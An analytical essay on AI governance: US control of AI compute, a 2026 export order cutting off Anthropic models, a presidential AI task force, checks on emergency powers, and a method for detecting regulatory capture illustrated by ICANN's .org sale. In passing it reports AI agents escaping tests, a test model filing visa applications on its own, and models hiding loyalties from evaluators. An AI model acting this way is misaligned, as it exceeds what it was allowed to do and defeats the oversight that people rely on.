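According to the UN's scientific panel, the US has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models (UN News, 2026). If countries had votes in proportion to this computing power, the US alone could pass anything that needed a simple majority or two-thirds. Under either rule, every other country would score zero on the Banzhaf index of voting power, because its vote could never change the result.

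These figures overstate how concentrated control is, because most American supercomputers belong to competing private companies, and the president can't simply tell them all what to do. But each new legal power over those companies brings 75% of the world's leading AI computing power closer to one person's control.

Everyone else depends on decisions made in the two countries. UN News reports that many developing countries use AI they can't build, inspect, audit or adapt. The Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* quotes the panel's warning that countries relying on foreign AI could lose "practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". A few weeks earlier, users of Anthropic's best models had lost more than practical control.

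### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the government's use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic argued it therefore had to disable the models for everyone, though its less powerful models kept working. People around the world lost access to Mythos and Fable for 18 days.

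Anthropic said the government had not given it specific details of the security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not judge it either. The department later authorised release to specific trusted partners.

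The growth figures in Anthropic's prospectus imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $2.3 billion every 18 days. If the two models brought in a quarter of that, the order cost the company about $570 million. California would need to prove 570 violations in court to fine a developer that much.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump gave the job of coordinating AI policy to a small group of officials on 4 October. As Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, its leaders are:

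- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
- Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office

They answer to Trump and the White House chief of staff. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, as members. Sacks, a venture capitalist, is the closest to an outsider.

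The force will reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the members Ruberry names represents those groups, so the force can consult them and then ignore their advice.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use work, and risks in "model control and accountability". Trump's appointments to that council in March 2026 included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen, a large donor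 to Leading the Future. People with a lot of money at stake may therefore help write the risk assessment. The task force could ask them for evidence and leave the conclusions to advisers with no shares in AI companies.

The Super Intelligence Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Clayton wants to prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

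The force has no statutory authority and no budget, but its members are much more powerful in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped from tests, and the Pentagon is a large customer for AI. Investigating the escapes is reasonable, and nothing suggests that Ferguson has used the investigation to win concessions on anything else. But a developer, or an evaluator such as METR, has to consider what the members could do in their other jobs if it disagrees with the force. Because the force answers to the president, it can help him supervise companies but can't restrain him.

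### Emergency powers and who checks them

The security case for letting officials act quickly is strong. A spy or criminal with access to a very capable model might use it within hours, while a legislature takes months to respond. The government may also be unable to publish its reasons without exposing the source that revealed the threat. Suppose each day of access carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a day, or $1.8 billion over 18 days, about three times the revenue that Anthropic may have lost. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees two other presidential directives from June as signs that the administration was becoming more cautious after giving companies considerable freedom.

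The calculation depends on the 1 in 1,000 figure, which nobody outside the government could check. US law also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court. The June order came only months after Anthropic refused to allow the defence department some uses of its models. No published evidence shows that the order was a punishment for that refusal, but this is hard to rule out because the order was secret and gave no detailed reasons. Whoever picks the trusted partners decides who gets the best AI, which could lead to the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

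A law could let the government act immediately and still limit its discretion. For example, an order could expire after 14 days unless a court heard the secret evidence and renewed it. Since 1978, the US has had a court that hears secret surveillance requests. For decades it usually heard only from the government and approved nearly everything, so a court for AI orders should also hear from a lawyer with security clearance who argues the other side.

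Automatic expiry matters because it requires those who want to extend an emergency to win the vote. In 2019, the House and 59 of the 100 US senators voted to end the national emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. Under that system, a president can keep an emergency going with the support of just over a third of one house. If emergencies expired unless Congress renewed them, the president would need a majority in both houses.

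### The UN, China and the talks between the two powers

Other governments might restrain a dominant state from outside. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of its scientific panel on AI, with only the US and Paraguay against and the other 74 member states abstaining or not voting. The US argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The panel published despite this opposition, but it can only inform governments. When Secretary-General Guterres presented its findings, he warned that governments and the public would lose influence over AI if it kept developing without common rules, according to a UN transcript. The vote shows that a large majority can create an institution over American objections, but not that it could make an American company or official do anything.

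China voted for the panel and has proposed institutions of its own. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, which called for all countries to have an equal right to develop and use AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Guterres spoke in Shanghai a year later at the opening of a conference and high-level meeting on AI governance (photograph in McNeil, 2026).

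China's offer appeals to countries that fear losing access to American models, and the June order made that fear more reasonable. But a host government can influence an organisation through staffing, funding and visas. Equal rights between states also don't protect citizens whose own government uses AI to control them. A smaller country could join for the training and computing power while refusing to let the host choose the organisation's head or control its budget.

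The US and China have also begun to negotiate directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

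The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The promise would help prevent accidents but would do much less to prevent a coup. It does not specify how many humans must be involved, so one general giving orders to 10,000 armed drones would satisfy it.

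An incident channel is probably the most valuable result so far. If an AI system escaped, either government could use the channel to explain what had happened before the other mistook it for an attack. Neither government has promised anyone that it will limit its own power at home.

### What smaller states can gain together

Countries outside the US and China have about 10% of the computing power in the panel's figures. If a group of them pooled half of this, the group would have about 5% of the total, or about a third of China's share. That is probably too little to keep up with the leading developers, but it could be enough to test foreign models and to keep hospitals and ministries running on open models if a foreign government cuts off access. The June order prompted calls in India to speed up work on the country's own AI. Pooling would cost each country much less than doing everything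 alone.

Some smaller states also control things the large ones need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. Their governments could ask for a say over powerful AI in return for continued supply, but large states have often pressured them instead. From 2019, after US lobbying, the Dutch government kept ASML from sending its most advanced machines to China. ASML also needs American parts, and Taiwan needs American weapons, so neither government could easily threaten to withhold supply on its own. A joint request from all the main supplier countries for something modest, such as access for inspectors, would be harder to punish.

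Treaties let smaller states bind one another, but often fail to cover the most dangerous activities. Stan notes that the EU ratified the Council of Europe's treaty on AI in May 2026. The treaty requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but lets them exempt activities that protect national security. A government preparing to use AI against its opponents would probably call that national security. Members could narrow this exemption by agreeing that it does not cover the use of AI against a legislature, a court or an election.

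### What the powerful would have to give up

Each of the main remedies takes a different power from the people who now hold it, and leaves them a different way round it.

| Remedy | What a government or developer gives up | How it could avoid the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Several parties must authorise the most dangerous uses | The ability to act alone | Appoint allies as the other parties, or copy the model |
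| Courts and legislatures must renew emergency orders | Secrecy and open-ended powers | Ignore the ruling, or issue a slightly different order |
| Published rules tell models what to refuse | Unconditional obedience from AI | Train a secret model without the rules |
| Foreign governments or the public own a stake | Some of the profits, and perhaps votes | Seize the shares, or give them no votes |

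Joint authorisation gives the most protection when the parties are independent. Suppose five people hold keys to a very powerful model. Each would approve an unlawful use 20% of the time, because of pressure or bad judgement, and a justified use 90% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Unlawful use goes ahead | Justified use goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 20% | 90% |
| Three of five | 6% | 99% |
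| Four of five | 0.7% | 92% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

Requiring three approvals is both safer than relying on one person and more likely to let a government get things done. But suppose the president controls three of the five keys and would attempt an unlawful use 20% of the time. Under the four-of-five rule, the president needs only one of the other two people, and the chance that an unlawful use is approved rises from 0.7% to about 7%. The keyholders should therefore owe their positions to different people. They might include the head of government, an opposition legislator, a judge, the developer and an allied government. This is similar to Forethought's plan for dividing the encrypted weights of an international project's models, and it has the same weakness, which is that anyone with a complete copy of the model doesn't need the keys.

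Published rules for how models behave cost less and can begin at once. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 tells Claude never to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. But the constitution covers only the company's general-access models, and Anthropic has said that some specialised models don't fully fit it, while military models are the ones that most need such a rule. A legislature could require every model the government buys to refuse such help, publish that requirement, and have assigned evaluators test the version soldiers use. Evaluators may still miss a model's well-hidden loyalty to a person or group, so this can't replace control over who may use the model.

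Ownership is a weaker restraint on governments. Under Bostrom's model, foreign shareholders would have a reason to object if the host government seized the company, but they might be unable to do more. A public stake can even increase the executive's power. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, so officials who make chip policy now also manage an investment in a chipmaker. An independent fund that paid its dividends to citizens would share the profits without giving a president another way to pressure a developer.

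### Why a dominant state might accept limits

A government that was certain of winning would have little selfish reason to accept these limits, but few governments can be that certain. Suppose a government thinks it has a 70% chance of reaching superintelligence before its rival. It values sole control at 100, an agreement that limits both sides at 80, and domination by its rival at 0. Racing then has an expected value of 70, so the government should prefer the agreement. If it thought its chance of winning was above 80%, it should prefer to race.

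The US, with five times China's share of the computing power, may think it has passed that point, but winning the race is worth much less if the winner loses control of its own system or a frightened rival sabotages its data centres. With a 90% chance of coming first and a 15% chance that the race ends in disaster for everyone, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.85 × 100, or about 77, which is again less than the agreement is worth. The US also has a commercial reason to accept limits on its power to switch off models overnight, since foreign hospitals and banks will hesitate to rely on American companies' models without them.

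These figures assume both sides will keep the agreement. Once the leading state has superintelligence, its promise is worth little, so some limits would have to be physical and in place beforehand, such as data centres that need an ally's approval to run. The best time to negotiate is while both sides still think they might lose.

A similar argument applies in domestic politics. Any power that Congress leaves to this president will pass to the next one, who may belong to the other party. Legislators on both sides therefore have a reason to support expiry dates and court review even if they trust the current president. This won't persuade a leader who expects never to leave office, but it might still persuade the generals, legislators and company executives whose cooperation that leader needs now and could soon do without.

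## Testing whether a body has been captured

A government or developer that accepts limits on its power has a reason to capture the body that enforces them, so critics will suspect capture whenever the body sides with a powerful member. Sometimes they will be wrong, and a false accusation can give people a reason to abolish a body that works.

### Three things to prove

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. They say that anyone who claims it should do three things:

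1. State what the public interest required, specifically enough that someone could show the statement to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the interest of an industry or another party.
3. Show that this party intended the change and acted in ways that could plausibly have caused a good part of it.

In the earlier example, a body cuts the testing period for new models from 90 days to 30. A critic might say that evaluators need at least 60 days to find dangerous flaws. An evaluator could disprove this by finding the same flaws in 30. To establish capture, the critic would also need records showing that a developer had pressed for the cut, because the body's own staff may have made a mistake.

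Industry seats on the board don't prove capture by themselves, since the members who hold them may lose every vote, or win because they are right. A decision that benefits industry isn't proof either. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one.

Motive is also weak evidence. In 1892 a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission, because the older it got, the more it would see things the railways' way. Scholars have often cited his letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss note that it is not direct evidence that his prediction came true.

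The public interest is the hardest of the three to establish. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws a legislature has passed as the standard. For a multi-stakeholder body, an investigator could use the charter, unless developers helped write it. The investigator would then need an outside standard, such as a national law or the recommendations of a citizens' assembly.

The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition "exceptionally demanding" and says that probably no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss think the old US airline regulator comes closest, but even there they find it hard to prove that airlines caused its decisions. According to The Regulatory Review, the law professor Sidney Shapiro has argued that when an agency frequently adopts rules that favour the companies it regulates, this "raises at least an inference of capture". Carpenter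 and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases but think false diagnoses are much more common.

A designer can use both standards, depending on what the remedy costs. Suppose publishing minutes costs $1 million, undetected capture would cost the public $1 billion, and there is a 1% chance that the body is captured. If publishing the minutes would expose and end capture half the time, its expected benefit is $5 million. An inference is enough to justify a remedy that cheap. Abolishing the body or taking away a group's seats should require evidence much closer to proof.

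Even when capture is proven, the right response depends on how severe it is. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Suppose a testing rule was worth $10 billion a year to the public until lobbying cut that to $6 billion. Abolishing the rule would cost the public the remaining $6 billion a year. In the same book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most regulation may be weakly captured, but that strong capture is far less common.

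They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Abolishing the rules would only give those companies more of what they want, which weakens Dickinson's case against new AI rules.

### How to run the test

US agencies must generally publish a draft rule, invite comments and consider them before they issue the final version. Researchers can therefore compare what each group asked for with what changed. An investigator could study an AI body in the same way if it kept similar records:

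1. Write down what the charter requires and what will count as an accepted request, before looking at any results.
2. Collect every draft, comment and record of a meeting, including drafts that the body never published.
3. Split each comment into single requests. For each one, record who made it, whether it would weaken or strengthen the rule, and whether the final text granted it.
4. Compare how often the body accepted similar requests from different stakeholder groups.
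5. Check the funding, appointments and meetings behind any difference that remains.

Two people should code each request separately, without knowing who made it. Birhane and colleagues' coders often disagreed at first, so some disagreement is likely here too. Software can help match comments to parts of a rule, but it shouldn't decide how much a change matters, because changing a single character can shorten a period from 90 days to 30.

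Raw acceptance rates can make a body look more or less captured than it is, as two hypothetical bodies show. In these examples, a clarification is a request for clearer wording, and a substantive request is one that would change what someone has to do.

| | Industry requests accepted | Civil society requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Body A, clarifications | 90 of 150 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Body A, substantive | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
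| **Body A, all requests** | **100 of 200 (50%)** | **28 of 100 (28%)** |
| Body B, clarifications | 24 of 40 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Body B, substantive | 48 of 160 (30%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| **Body B, all requests** | **72 of 200 (36%)** | **36 of 100 (36%)** |

Body A treats the two groups identically. Industry does 22 percentage points better overall only because it mostly asks for clarifications, which are easier to grant. At Body B, industry wins its substantive requests two and a half times as often as the other group, even though the body seems perfectly fair. If Body B treated the groups alike, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 1% of the time.

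Real agencies do accept clarifications more readily. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of US rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when the request was substantive.

The investigator should next check who funds the civil society groups. The economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found that after receiving grants from a company, non-profits tended to send regulators comments resembling the company's own. When they did, regulators' discussion of the final rule was also closer to the company's comments. Suppose groups that developers fund made 20 of civil society's 50 substantive requests to body B, and the body accepted five of those 20. Independent groups then won only one of their 30 requests, or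 3%.

Body B may still have had good reasons for its decisions. Suppose reviewers find that 30 of industry's 48 successful requests weakened a protection in the charter, and that published evidence justified only 12 of those 30, so the other 18 need an explanation. If developers met privately with the body's staff in the month before 15 of those 18 decisions, but before only 34 of the 112 decisions that went against them, private access may be part of the explanation. But companies might seek meetings mainly about requests they already expect to win, so the investigator should read the minutes and ask staff when they changed their minds.

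None of these tests will detect a rule that a company kept off the agenda. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) describes research on 36 rules from the US transportation department, which had invited comments on them before writing a draft. The early commenters seemed to influence the drafts and to prevent regulations they didn't want. This is another reason for a body to record the proposals it drops.

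### What studies of US rules have found

Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) is the best-known evidence that businesses influence rulemaking. It covers more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only businesses' comments influenced the content of final rules, and businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

Susan Webb Yackee, one of the two, later wrote that this does not necessarily mean business has captured the agencies. In her own study of transportation rules, businesses seemed to influence some rules but not dominate. She suggests that state and local officials may have helped prevent capture by giving the department other information. This kind of research can show that rules moved towards what businesses wanted, but it doesn't measure whether they moved away from the public interest.

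A company's interests can also differ from its owners'. *Comments that Count* examined letters that listed companies sent to the US securities regulator about corporate governance. Most favoured managers, and the regulator was more likely to cite these companies' letters and to make important changes that suited them, at shareholders' expense. The researchers used the regulator's citations to trace changes to particular letters, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025). An AI body could make such tracing easier by listing, beside each change, the comments that led to it. Coders should also record who inside a company would benefit, because a developer's executives and its safety staff may want different things.

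In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) matched about 70,000 comments to individual requirements in rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency revised 69% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some rules may attract many comments and also need a lot of revision, so comparisons between rules can mislead. Body B's 18-point gap would be weaker evidence of capture if most of industry's successes came from one badly drafted rule.

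Researchers have also begun to study comments on AI. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 US agencies, and used an AI model to extract the sources that each comment cited. Companies cited less than every other kind of organisation. Comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from companies of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate.

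About half of the companies' comments cited the company's own work, but other organisations cited their own work about as often. Only 38 of the 779 commenters, including companies, campaign groups and universities, made 55% of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators by controlling information through public comments alone.

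That conclusion is reasonable but narrow. The study examined what commenters supplied, not what regulators did with it, and many of the 40 proceedings have not yet produced a rule. It also excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. Companies that can phone officials directly have less need to put their evidence in public comments. According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic substances found that the regulated companies dominated informal meetings with officials and submitted most of the detailed comments.

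### The attempted sale of .org

ICANN, the internet's naming body, involves companies, governments, engineers and campaigners in its decisions. In 2002 it chose the Public Interest Registry, a non-profit that belongs to the Internet Society, to run .org, the domain many charities use. It did so partly because the registry had promised to respond to the needs of non-commercial users, according to a letter from California's attorney general that Gizmodo quotes. That promise can serve as the statement of the public interest.

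In June 2019 ICANN renewed the registry's contract and removed a cap that had limited price rises to 10% a year. The attorney general wrote in his letter, which IP Twins (2020) also quotes, that more than 3,000 comments had opposed this and only six individuals had supported it. ICANN's staff said the change brought .org into line with the standard contract for newer domains. There were about 10 million .org addresses, so each extra dollar on the yearly price would bring the registry's owner about $10 million a year and cost most charities a dollar or two.

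On 13 November the Internet Society announced that it was selling the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. One Ethos executive, Nora Abusitta-Ouri, had been a senior official at ICANN, and Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive until 2016, advised the firm. Hundreds of non-profit organisations joined a campaign against the sale, and in January 2020 protesters gathered outside ICANN's headquarters in Los Angeles. Marc Rotenberg, a founding board member of the registry, called the secrecy of the deal "a failure of process", as EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020) reported.

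The removal of the caps meets the first two requirements fairly well. Charities lost protection from steep price rises, and the registry became free to charge more. The number of hostile comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because many people used a template from a trade association for domain-name investors, who also profit from low prices. ICANN could fairly give less weight to repeated comments, but it still had to answer the argument they made.

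The published evidence doesn't meet the third requirement. Nothing made public shows that Ethos, or the former officials who worked with it, persuaded ICANN to remove the caps, although Ethos had a motive and contacts, and the sale came less than five months after the removal. In December 2022 an independent review panel found that ICANN had broken its own bylaws on openness and transparency when it removed the caps. Such secrecy makes capture harder to rule out, but it isn't evidence of who influenced the decision.

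For the sale, by contrast, intent and action are easy to show because Ethos openly sought ICANN's consent. But ICANN refused, so its policy did not change. ICANN may have been captured in 2019, but this is unproven, and the attempt to transfer .org to private investors failed in 2020.

### Who stopped the sale?

ICANN's own process helped opponents of the change in ownership by giving them more than five months to organise. The registry needed ICANN's consent to change owners, and ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* records that ICANN asked the registry for more information in December, February and April. ICANN says its board also considered more than 30 letters from stakeholders and comments from a public forum.

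They also had time to interest California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who had legal power over ICANN because it is a Californian non-profit. ICANN (2020) announced on 30 January that he had asked for information about the sale, and on 15 April he urged ICANN to reject it. OnlineDomain's *California Attorney General slams ICANN, ISOC and PIR* (2020) quotes his complaint that the buyer and sellers had refused to answer many critical questions from the public.

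Becerra's letter arrived hours before ICANN's board was due to decide (CircleID, 2020). ICANN replied that he had not taken account of the registry's recent efforts to become more accountable, but it put off the decision until 4 May, the fourth postponement (Associations Now, 2020). On 30 April the board refused consent. It thought refusing would better serve the public interest, and Ethos objected angrily (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*).

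Nonprofit Quarterly (2020) credited both stakeholders and the attorney general, Xavier Becerra. The comparison with the price caps suggests that Becerra mattered more. In 2019 ICANN removed the caps despite thousands of objections, and no outside authority intervened. In 2020 it again received many objections, but this time an official who could take it to court supported them. Domain Name Wire suggested that ICANN may have weighed a legal fight with Ethos against one with Becerra.

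The two decisions differed in other ways. The sale attracted far more publicity, and it would have left the registry with $360 million of debt, which gave the board its own reason to refuse. Nobody outside the board knows how it would have voted in mid-April without the letter. Most likely, the multi-stakeholder process delayed the sale long enough for an outside authority to stop it.

The founders of an AI body could require 90 days' notice of any major decision and register the body in a place, such as an American state, where a public official can enforce its charter. Other countries may object to giving one American state this power over a global body, so an international arbitration panel might be more acceptable, provided that civil society groups could bring cases to it.

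### A checklist of warning signs

None of the signs below proves capture, but even one is a reason to ask questions. If several point to the same party and the body cannot explain them, someone independent of both the party and the body should test the case against all three of Carpenter and Moss's requirements.

| Warning sign | What would clear the body |
|---|---|
| One group wins far more of its substantive requests than the others | The gap disappears in a comparison of similar requests within the same rule, or published evidence explains it |
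| Decisions repeatedly weaken protections in the charter | Independent tests show that the public lost nothing |
| Successful requests tend to follow private meetings | Dated records show that staff had already reached the same view, or that other groups could reply before the decision |
| Campaign groups support a developer's position | They take no money from it, or they held the same position before it funded them |
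| Members or staff leave to work for a developer | They had voted or advised in the same way as colleagues who stayed |
| Proposals that a developer dislikes never reach a vote | The body recorded why it dropped each one, and dropped other groups' proposals for similar reasons |
| The body overrides almost all public comments | It answered their main arguments in public before it decided |
| The body has never refused its most powerful member anything costly | That member has never asked for anything that the charter forbids |
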